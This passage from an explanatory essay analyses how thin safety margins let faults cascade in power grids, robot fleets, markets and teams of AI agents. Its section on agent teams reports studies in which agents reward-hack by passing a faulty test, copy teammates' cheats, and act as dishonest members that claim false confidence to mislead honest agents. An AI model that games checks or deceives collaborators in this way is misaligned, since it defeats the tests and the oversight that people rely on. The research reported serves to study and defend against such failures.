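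An operator can run the usual single-fault check on a plan from any of these tools and reject the plan if it fails. This makes a neural network's mistakes much less dangerous if the check covers the right things. The standard check would have missed the relays in Spain no matter who or what had drawn up the plan. Albustami and Taha's method, which uses no machine learning, does examine them. In their simulations, while the relays' timers were still running, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection.

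## Teams of language-model agents with one bad member

The members of a team of AI agents affect one another mainly through text, much as Spain's power plants did through voltage. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and often tools, such as the ability to run code. Other agents write much of what it reads, so if one makes a mistake, the next may take the mistake as fact and build on it.

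### How teams divide the work

Developers usually give each agent a role. In a software team, for example, one agent analyses the request, another writes the code and a third tests it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, sort such teams into three structures:

- In a *chain*, messages travel one way, for example from the analyst to the coder to the tester.
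- In a *flat* or fully connected team, all members exchange messages and nobody is in charge.
- In a *hierarchy*, one agent directs the others or judges their work, and those below it may also talk to each other.

A team's structure affects which agents receive an error and whether any of them has a second version to compare it with. A tester at the end of a chain may see only the code, so if the analyst misread the request, good code for the wrong task can pass. The slack in such a team comes from repeated work and checking. Both take extra computing, so a chain in which each agent works once uses less computing but has very little slack.

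### One faulty agent in three structures

Huang and colleagues introduced faults in two ways. In some runs, a program rewrote one agent's role so that it still did its job but added mistakes that were hard to notice. In other runs, a program changed the agent's messages before they reached the other agents, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines. Only one agent was faulty at a time, and the others were not told about the fault.

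The researchers tested six existing team designs, two for each structure. Each team had two to five members. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are far behind current ones. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, 100 sentences that are hard to translate without common sense, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to judge.

One faulty agent lowered performance by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat teams and 5.5% in hierarchies. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The exact sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies without explaining the difference. Performance fell most in programming (22.6%), where one slightly wrong line can ruin the result, and least in translation (4.7%), where small errors usually do less damage.

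Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did well because the top agent saw several versions of the same work. If so, the protection came from duplicated work, and a top agent that received only one version would add little. The experiment can't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of duplication, because the six designs also differed in size and roles.

A faulty agent that gives instructions can also do more damage than one that follows them. When the researchers moved the fault from the coder to the agent that directs the coder, two teams each solved about seven or eight fewer of the 164 programming problems.

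Without faults, teams scored on average about five points higher than a single agent. One faulty member could lower a team's score to the single agent's level or below.

The researchers then tried two safeguards on the programming problems. In one test, they told every agent that it could challenge what it received. In the other, they added an inspector, an extra agent that read and corrected every message. The table shows the percentage of problems that a three-agent chain solved.

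| | No safeguard | Challenges | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty role | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the safeguards recovered 96% of the loss in one case and 93% in the other. They hardly changed the score when nothing was wrong, so their main drawback here is the extra computing. Letting the agents raise challenges recovered most of the loss without adding an agent, which suggests that they could already find many of the errors but did not treat this as part of their task.

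Some teams did better with a fault than without one. In one example, a teammate noticed an obvious planted error and asked for a correction, and the correction also removed an older error that no one had noticed.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent can also harm its team by appearing to succeed when it hasn't. *Reward hacking* means passing an automated check without doing what the check is supposed to measure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether this behaviour passes from one agent to another. The 17 experiments, all with plans fixed in advance, involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Four fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

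Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that passed the faulty test.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

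A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so cheating could start without a bad member. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68. Part of the problem was therefore the shared check and how the instructions described it.

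Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents seem to treat approval as permission, but the cheat also shows them a way to pass when no honest code can, and it does so even after rejection if it stays in the record. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would stop the copying.

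A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat was accepted. With no label on the cheat, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning in the team chat, compared with 82% when the warning came after the record had accepted the cheat. A second warning also helped. In one experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

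The planted cheater can't have caused all of this cheating. About 21 of the 191 other agents free to choose (11%) cheated in the first round, and the planted one had only six neighbours. A likely explanation is that agents also cheated after seeing honest teammates fail. In a follow-up experiment, when six honest teammates had visibly failed the test, 14% of agents cheated without having seen a cheat, while none did in small teams with an empty record. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on the other problem that Vaid gave these networks.

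The habit lasted within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not, so a restart removed most of the effect.

The effect of an accepted cheat varied widely between models. With one in the record, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

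The high rates occurred when honest work could not pass the tests. Agents with a solvable task would have less reason to copy a cheat. But faulty tests are common in real software, and even a rate much lower than 94% would matter.

### Why teams check less

A team can do harm even if none of its members is faulty. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. Each team had a project manager that split the task into eight parts and eight coders that each wrote one part.

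One task was to build a program that decides whether to treat or discharge patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

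With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves when working alone, or in one team task, is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will behave in another task.

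The researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice harm, and to fix the harm they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each coder keeps to its own part and none takes charge of whether the whole program is safe.

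The researchers then made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the complete program and free to change any file. This raised the safety score by 26 points over the ordinary team. A safety document written by the project manager raised it by 15 points, and using both raised it by 32. The combination was the most reliable remedy across models and tasks, though it closed only part of the gap for one model on the news task.

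Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Challenges and inspectors worked in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but the mistakes there were planted in messages, where a careful reader could find them. In the sepsis task, each part could look fine, and the missed patients appeared only when somebody ran the whole program.

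The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is strongest in the sepsis task. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models were Anthropic's. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements.

Adding a safety lead also gives the team one more member that others depend on, and a faulty lead could do more harm than a faulty coder. The study did not test a faulty lead, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that agents abandoned plans that met the required standards when a teammate with apparent authority preferred something else.

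### Random failures and majority votes

Other experiments suggest that more agents and more connections make a team safer. In tests by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, each agent answered a question, saw its neighbours' answers, revised its own over two more rounds, and then took part in a majority vote. In every round, each agent had a probability p of giving a random answer instead. The researchers measured resilience as

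R = (average accuracy as p goes from 0 to 1) / (accuracy when p = 0).

A score of 1 would mean that failures made no difference. Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links, and on a chess task, teams still performed much better than a single agent as errors became more frequent. However, adding links did not always help. In networks designed with the ResMAS method for mathematics problems, ten agents scored 0.81 with either 10 or 30 links, while twenty agents with 20 links scored 0.85.

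This is consistent with the results for chains, because a vote can outweigh one agent's error, while a single error can spoil a series of dependent steps. Suppose five agents are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another. They can vote on a yes-or-no question, or each can do one step of a job that fails if any step is wrong.

| | Majority vote is right | All five steps are right |
|---|---|---|
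| Five ordinary agents | 99.1% | 59.0% |
| One agent is always wrong | 94.8% | 0% |
| It also persuades one other | 72.9% | 0% |
| It persuades two others | 0% | 0% |

A team that votes can easily tolerate one member that is merely wrong. If that member is also persuasive, the team loses this protection, because each agent it persuades switches a vote from the right answer to the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues simulated random failures, so wrong answers were unlikely to support one another. More links between agents help in that case because each agent can compare more answers, but the same links would let a persuasive agent spread its wrong answer to more of the team.

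### The classical limit on liars

A *Byzantine* fault is one in which a member may do anything, including telling different members different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can exchange messages. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. If traitors can put anything in a message, this is possible only when more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. Tolerating f traitors therefore takes at least 3f + 1 generals, which is four for one traitor and seven for two.

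A group of three cannot guarantee that its loyal members will agree if one member is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Ann, a lieutenant, to attack, and Ben, the other lieutenant, tells her that he was ordered to retreat. If Ben is lying, the commander is loyal and Ann must attack. If the commander is the traitor and gave them different orders, Ann hears the same messages, so she attacks in that case too. Ben, who did receive an order to retreat, retreats by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

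If a third lieutenant is added, each lieutenant compares three reports and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the two true reports outnumber the false one. If the commander lies, the three loyal lieutenants pass on what they heard, so they all compare the same three reports and reach the same decision.

The limit applies to the worst possible liar, and it concerns whether the loyal generals agree, not whether their decision is right. If they all attack, they have succeeded even if attacking was a mistake. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and a group that simply talks things over may not follow one.

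Language-model agents often fail to agree with one another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any of them. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without bad members ended in valid agreement, and most of the others ran out of time. The agents ran on two small models. The larger succeeded in 67% of runs and the smaller in 16%, so stronger models would probably do better. Bad members lowered the success rate further, mainly by preventing a decision rather than by steering the group to a wrong one. Even when there were no bad members, mentioning that some might exist reduced the larger model's success rate from 75% to 59%.

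In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave 15 honest agents a similar task and added bad agents that tried to keep them from agreeing. Under the classical limit, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven bad ones. With only two, the honest agents agreed in zero to eight of ten trials, depending on how random the models' answers were set to be.

The researchers then put an ordinary program between the agents. Before an agent saw the others' proposals, the program removed the highest and lowest numbers, one from each end for every bad member. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. The program still worked when it removed six numbers from each end and there were no bad members, so unnecessary filtering did almost no harm in that task.

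The program worked even with more bad members than the limit allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their bad agents pushed for extreme numbers, which the program is designed to remove, and that a subtler liar might get through. The bad agents also sent everyone the same number, so they never told the kind of lie that defeats Ann and Ben.

Plans and written answers can't be sorted and trimmed as easily as numbers. One option is for a leader to propose an answer and the other agents to vote on it. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) point out that several bad leaders in a row can delay the decision, and that a majority may accept a mediocre proposal even when a better answer exists. In their design, several evaluator agents score all the answers instead, which works as long as most evaluators are honest.

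### Six bad members out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that language-model teams can tolerate far more faulty members than the classical limit, which is two in a team of seven. In their first experiment, six of seven agents were "malicious", yet the team answered seven to nine of ten mathematics questions correctly, depending on how the agents were connected.

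But the six "malicious" agents tried to answer correctly. They ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the seventh agent's GPT-4o mini. Before any discussion, 63% to 71% of all answers were right, whereas at most 14% could have been if six of the seven agents had always been wrong. The researchers also chose the ten questions to separate strong models from weak ones. The experiment shows that a team can cope with weak members and sometimes correct them, but it does not test the limit.

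Zheng and colleagues built on this with a method in which agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. One version estimates confidence from a model's internal activity. When all seven agents were connected in that version, a single strong agent led the six weaker ones to the right answer on every question.

Confidence is a useful guide only if every agent reports it honestly. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with one dishonest agent that always claimed complete confidence. On common-sense questions in a fully connected team of seven, the accuracy of the four strong honest agents fell from 85% to 17%.

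In the researchers' own method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to a set number of those that score worse than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. In the same setting, the strong agents went from 83% to 82%. The researchers also tested four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol against three dishonest ones on competition mathematics. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% when they relied on the confidence other agents claimed, but only to 93% when they judged the answers themselves.

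Three liars out of seven also exceeds the classical limit, but these agents had a different task. They could work out the answer independently, and the liars did not need to agree with anyone. If every honest member finds the right answer, a simple majority is enough, so tolerating f liars takes 2f + 1 members, or seven for three liars.

The protection requires many model calls. Each agent calls its model once to answer, then twice in each round, once to score and once to revise. Seven agents over six rounds make 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls for one question. The method also depends on agents judging answers well, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own mistake.

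### Ability and conduct

Most of the teams that coped well with bad members could reliably tell good answers from bad. On a mathematics problem, a stronger model can protect its team by reworking the solution and finding a confident teammate's mistake. In Vaid's experiments, the check itself was wrong, so being able to write correct code did not help an agent pass. Whether an agent copied the cheat depended on whether it followed the written rule or its teammates' example. Greater ability also gave no consistent protection in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, where the most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other.

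Adding members also helps less when they all run on the same model. Zhou and colleagues drew each agent's failures independently, but twenty agents running a model that tends to copy accepted cheats share that tendency, so they may all give the same wrong answer. A team that mixes models would probably be safer, but Vaid's large networks all used gpt-5.6-luna, so we can't tell from them how much difference mixing would make.

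The results show that honest members are of limited use if they say nothing. A quarter of the agents in each network submitted only honest code. On the problem where cheating spread, it reached 30% after three rounds when these agents stayed silent and 12% when they warned the others that the test was faulty.

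## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases differ in how far the damage spread. One stalled car could cause many crashes at a simulated intersection, while a faulty trading program nearly ruined the firm that ran it but did not bring down the market. The table compares the main cases, including some in which no component malfunctioned.

| Case | What was coordinated | Missing slack | What deviated | How it spread | What stopped it | Evidence |
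|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-free intersection | Reserved crossings | Time between cars, and their own collision avoidance | One car stalled | The manager kept sending cars in, and 91 crashed | Refusing new reservations, which cut the total to about 3 | Simulation |
| Late warehouse robots | Paths timed step by step | Empty steps between robots | Robots lost steps at random | Others needed new paths, 19 times a run | A one-step buffer, which left about 4 replans | Simulation |
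| Ocado's Erith fire, 2021 | Robots on one plan | Perhaps space between robots | Two robots collided, for unknown reasons | They hit a third and started a fire | Fire controls, with under 1% of the grid damaged | Real event |
| Robotaxis in Wuhan, 2026 | Cars using shared services | A way to clear the road without those services | Probably the data link or a server | At least 100 cars stopped | Not disclosed | Real event |
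| Robotaxis in San Francisco, 2025 | Cars sharing remote staff | Staff time | A power cut darkened traffic lights | Requests queued, with 1,593 long stops | Waymo suspended service, and most cars drove on | Real event |
| Flash crash, 2010 | No joint plan, but linked prices | Willing buyers | A sale of 75,000 contracts that ignored price | Rapid resales, linked markets, then simultaneous withdrawals | Probably a five-second pause | Real event |
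| Knight Capital, 2012 | No joint plan | A working order limit | One server ran old code | A failed repair spread it to seven more | Other traders absorbed the orders, and Knight lost over $460 million | Real event |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Least-cost dispatch | Fast voltage control | Several things, with no single cause | Each disconnection raised the voltage for other plants | Relays on the lines to France | Real event |
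| Chain of three AI agents | Work passed along | Checking and repeated work | One faulty agent | Problems solved fell from 76% to 43% | Challenges and an inspector, which restored 75% | Experiment |
| AI agents that copy cheating | A shared record of submitted code | None obvious, as the test was faulty | One accepted cheat | 94% of agents who saw it cheated | Early warnings, in part | Experiment |

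The real events show that such failures happen, but they are poor evidence on whether efficiency caused them, because nobody can rerun the flash crash, for example, with twice as many buyers. In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same fault with more or less slack and compare the results. The Iberian panel came closest to doing this for a real event, with a simulation in which larger reserves of reactive power prevented the cascade.

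The table can't show how often tightly coordinated systems fail, since most of the cases were included because something went wrong. It leaves out, for example, the days when Ocado's robots pass one another at close range without a fire.

### The general argument

The worry about tight coordination rests on three premises:

1. Optimization removes margins that its objective does not value.
2. Members then rely on each other's exact behaviour, because little margin is left to absorb a difference.
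3. One deviation therefore invalidates many members' actions at once.

If all three hold, a small fault in an efficient system should do a lot of harm. The intersection case fits this pattern almost perfectly, but most of the other cases fit it only in part.

### Whether optimization removed the margins

Dresner and Stone rejected a longer buffer because it would have made their intersection less efficient, and Red Eléctrica chose which plants to cut back based on price, without considering voltage. In both cases, neglecting a safety margin improved performance or saved money.

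Knight Capital doesn't fit the pattern of safety margins being optimized away, because it had a limit but had never connected it to the router. The flash crash fits only partly. Markets keep little spare buying capacity because it is expensive, but much of the E-mini market's capacity disappeared because of bad news that day, not because anyone had optimized it away.

Optimization also preserves a margin if somebody makes it a requirement. Power companies accept higher costs to satisfy the single-fault rule, and a cheaper plan that breaks it isn't valid. The premise is true only of margins that appear in neither the objective nor the limits.

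A more informative test of the premise is whether somebody gave up a margin to get more out of the system. Somebody did at the intersection and in Spain's dispatch, and probably in staffing Waymo's remote team, though Waymo has not said how it chose the team's size. Knight saved a little money by not having a second person check the new code, but if every missing safeguard counted as slack lost to efficiency, no failure could count against the premise.

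### Whether members relied on exact behaviour

In the intersection and Ocado cases, the machines depend on each other's exact movements. The cars ignore what their sensors detect inside the intersection, and the robots pass with less than 10 millimetres between them.

In other cases, the parts depend on each other less. A trader needs somebody to buy, but not any particular firm. A Spanish solar plant could run without its neighbours following a precise schedule, as long as the voltage stayed below the level at which its relay would disconnect it. In Wuhan, at least 100 robotaxis stopped even though they hardly depended on each other.

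In these cases, members therefore rely more often on a shared condition, such as a working server or a normal voltage, than on a neighbour's exact behaviour. They can rely on a shared condition even when the gaps between them are large. This reliance is also harder to notice, because each member detects nothing abnormal until the condition fails.

### Whether one deviation spoiled many plans

How far a deviation spreads depends heavily on how the other components respond. At the intersection, the manager's response determined whether a stalled car led to a pile-up. Under Fioravantes and colleagues' Check Before Moving rule, one robot's short pause causes only a short delay, even if the plan has no slack. Knight's 4 million trades left most other firms' plans intact because those firms could still sell to Knight even though it was buying by mistake.

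The worst real events better fit a different argument, in which many members depend on the same condition, respond in the same way when it deteriorates, and so make it worse. Disconnecting or stopping was reasonable for each Spanish power plant, trading firm or San Francisco robotaxi, but it made things worse for the others.

This argument doesn't cover every case either. In Wuhan, one car stopping did not cause the next to stop, and at the intersection, the problem was that cars failed to respond. The argument also gives efficiency a smaller role. Thin margins make the shared condition easier to lose, but the harm afterwards comes from how similar the responses are.

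Kolt and colleagues expect such similarity among AI systems because agents with similar designs can share a weakness to the same type of attack. They also think AI systems in closed environments, or with few connections to other systems, probably pose less severe risks. The Erith fire is consistent with that, as the physical damage stayed inside one building.

### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

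Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999), he argues that major accidents become almost inevitable in systems that have both tight coupling and *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand.

Perrow thought safeguards might not help, because each one adds parts and therefore complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes one of his examples. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

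The Iberian blackout fits this theory well because the measures that damped the oscillations also raised the voltage. Knight's reused software switch fits too. At the intersection, however, tight coupling was dangerous even without complexity, since anyone could have predicted that cars programmed to ignore a wreck would hit it.

Perrow relies mainly on accident histories, which are good evidence of how such accidents unfold but can't establish that they are inevitable. The theory doesn't specify how often accidents should happen or by when, so ten years without one would not refute it, even though any accident seems to confirm it.

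Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied organisations that do dangerous, complicated work and rarely fail: American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the grid operations of a Californian utility. A carrier replaces almost its whole crew about every forty months, yet it launches and lands aircraft on a crowded deck with few serious errors. The researchers credit constant retraining and an unusual rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Nobody punishes a sailor for being wrong.

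Dulac and colleagues think these cases support Perrow more than they refute him. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. A carrier in peacetime also has a lot of slack, because it can usually delay or divert its aircraft. Dulac and colleagues also note that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered units within larger organisations, which may not be typical of the whole.

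One of Rochlin and colleagues' own observations supports the case for slack. The Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation before deployment to save money. The crew still managed, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's pessimism. They argue that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and that designers can often make a system safer by simplifying it, for instance by removing a hazard or separating the system's parts. The intersection case supports their argument, since refusing new reservations is a very simple rule.

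Having the authority to stop helps only if there is time to use it. Vaid's warnings mostly failed once the team had accepted a cheat into its record, and Spain's operators ran out of time to connect their idle reactors by hand.

### Strong against expected shocks, weak against others

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, offer a mathematical reason why an optimized system can be both robust and fragile. Their model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each with a tree or empty. A spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one. The yield is

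Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩,

where ρ is the share of squares with trees and ⟨f⟩ is the average share that burns.

If somebody plants trees at random, the yield rises until roughly 59% of the squares are full. Beyond that, one connected cluster tends to span the forest, and a single spark can destroy most of it. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle's program added trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9. The resulting forest has lines of empty squares that act as firebreaks, spaced more closely where sparks are more common.

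A smaller example shows what the planner gives up. Suppose a forest has 100 trees in the west, 100 in the east, and enough firebreaks to make 12 plots of any size. A spark burns the whole plot it hits. If 90% of sparks land in the west, the best division is nine plots in the west and three in the east.

| Where sparks land | Average trees lost with 9 plots west, 3 east | Average trees lost with 6 plots on each side |
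|---|---|---|
| 90% in the west, as planned | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Half on each side | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| 90% in the east | 31.1 | 16.7 |

The optimized forest loses 20% fewer trees when the forecast is right, but 87% more if the pattern reverses. It is also sensitive to small flaws. If a tree grows in a gap between two eastern plots, a fire there can burn 67 trees instead of 33.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest model does not realistically represent any specific system. They say power grids and computer networks have similar features, but such resemblances are weak evidence. Still, the idea describes the single-fault rule and R2IM well, since both protect against one independent fault but not against a shared one.

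Some statistical evidence comes from blackouts. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) reports that Stubna and Fowler fitted a version of this theory to the sizes of North American blackouts. The fit improved when they allowed for some badly placed resources, so the grid was probably not as well optimized as the pure theory assumes. *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes* (2023) describes the theory as more suitable for certain failures without cascades. That is a serious limitation here, because a firebreak in the model either holds or doesn't, whereas a failed power line puts more load on the others.

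### Grids that drift towards large blackouts

Dobson, Carreras and their colleagues have a theory of how a power grid can become fragile without anyone choosing a fragile design. Electricity demand grows by about 2% a year, and economic pressure encourages companies to use existing lines more heavily. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved. Safety margins therefore shrink while the grid is reliable and recover after it fails, which keeps the grid near the point where large cascades become likely.

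They show why that point is so sharp with a simple model of 1,000 identical components, each of which fails when its load exceeds 1. The initial loads are spread evenly between some minimum and 1. A small disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and each failure then adds another 0.0004 to the load of every other component.

| Average initial load | New failures caused by each failure | Chance that nothing fails | Typical result |
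|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Cascades die out |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | Cascades of many sizes |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | An 80% chance that all 1,000 fail |

At an average load of 0.9, the loads lie between 0.8 and 1. An extra load of 0.0004 is 0.2% of that range, so it pushes about two of the 1,000 components over the limit, and each of those pushes two more over. Raising the average load from 0.8 to 0.9 increases use of the system by 12.5% and makes total collapse the usual outcome.

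To study the drift, the researchers simulated a grid over many years, with growing demand and line upgrades after each blackout. The average load on the lines settled at about 70% of their limits. The researchers then suppressed line failures whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded, as very capable operators might. Small failures became rarer, but in the long run large ones became more common. Only blackouts led to upgrades in the model, so fewer small blackouts presumably meant fewer upgrades.

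The sizes of real blackouts are consistent with this theory. Dobson and colleagues cite data from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China in which large blackouts are far more common than they would be if components failed independently. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen found that in 19 years of North American records, blackouts above a given size were about ten times as common as those above ten times that size. If damage grows in proportion to size, large blackouts do at least as much damage in total as the more frequent small ones.

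But other mechanisms can produce the same pattern of sizes, including Carlson and Doyle's. Weron and Simonsen also doubt the self-organization explanation because of the timing of the blackouts. About 30% happened in July and August, and the gaps between blackouts did not follow the distribution they would expect from such a system. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, note that more recent studies found mostly very small or very large blackouts, with few in between. They attribute the difference to assumptions such as how much overload a line tolerates and how overloaded lines fail.

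The most direct test compares the simulated grid with records from western North America. In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues got a good match with networks of 1,553 and 2,504 connection points. With the most detailed network, of 19,402 points, the match was poor until they made overloaded lines in its outer branches ten times less likely to fail. They had a physical reason for lowering that probability, but they chose the size of the reduction to fit the data, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. A match in blackout sizes also doesn't show that margins in real grids shrink during quiet years. Dobson and colleagues leave open how close real grids are to the balance they describe.

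The model could not have produced the Iberian blackout, because it assumes the same voltage everywhere and has lines fail from overload. Spain's lines were lightly loaded, and its voltage was too high. A grid can move away from one limit and towards another that nobody is monitoring. *Improving power-grid systems via topological changes* notes that adding or strengthening a line can also make a grid perform worse, although its simulations suggest that this does not happen near the state towards which grids organize themselves.

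### When protection costs little

Strong protection can require giving up surprisingly little performance. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim consider the problem of choosing the most valuable set from 200 items without exceeding a total weight of 4,000 units. Each item's true weight may differ from its listed weight by up to 10%. The planner picks a number, Γ, and then chooses a set that stays within the limit even if any Γ of its items have their maximum weight.

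| Protection | Total value | Loss of value | Chance of exceeding the weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Γ = 0) | 5,592 | none | Substantial |
| About 37 items at their heaviest | 5,506 | 1.54% | At most 0.57% |
| All items at their heaviest (Γ = 200) | 5,283 | 5.5% | Zero |

Partial protection works so well because the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, so items heavier than expected tend to offset lighter ones. The typical total error grows only with the square root of the number of items. For 200 items, it is about 14 items' worth, so a plan that allows for 37 has a wide margin. Even full protection, which reduces the usable weight by about 9%, loses fairly little value because the planner can leave out the items that add least.

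Neither advantage is guaranteed elsewhere. At the crossing in the introductory example, a 1.0-second buffer reduced throughput by 40%, because each gap protects against one late car and can't be extended with time from a gap further back. Partial protection would also fail if one fault affected every item. If a faulty scale makes every item 10% heavier than its label, allowing for 37 heavier items is not nearly enough.

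### Shared reserves and faster detection

Coordination can also reduce the total slack a system needs. Suppose ten regions each have to cover the loss of a 1,000 MW power plant. If they operate separately, they need 10,000 MW of reserve in total. If they are connected and only one plant fails at a time, a shared reserve of 1,000 MW covers the loss, as long as the lines can carry the power to the region that needs it.

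The saving depends on failures happening at different times. If all ten regions lose a plant in the same hour, they are 9,000 MW short if connected, whereas separate regions would keep their power. Waymo's remote staff were also a shared reserve, and the power cut exposed the same weakness.

A coordinator can also detect problems that no single member can, and respond for the whole group. The intersection manager did this by closing the junction, and Zahrádka and colleagues' server did it by replanning around delays. So the central control that makes small margins possible can also limit the damage, provided that information about the fault reaches it and it is not the part that failed.

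### Bad settings and poor maintenance

Some failures had causes largely unrelated to efficiency, such as Knight's incomplete software update, the wrongly set relays in Spain and the faulty charging unit at Andover. Dobson and colleagues list poor maintenance and incorrect settings among the ordinary reasons grid components fail.

This is a strong objection to blaming every such failure on thin margins, but the two causes can combine. Dobson and colleagues point out that failures affect each other more strongly when components are heavily loaded. Operators also have fewer options then. A wrong setting that has no effect on a lightly loaded grid may start a cascade on a heavily loaded one.

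How much of the harm came from efficiency differs from case to case. Efficiency caused most of it in the simulated intersection, since the stalled car was an ordinary breakdown, but much less of it in Spain. At Knight, more slack in the market would only have given the router more shares to trade.

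## Design rules for keeping buffers, and what they cost

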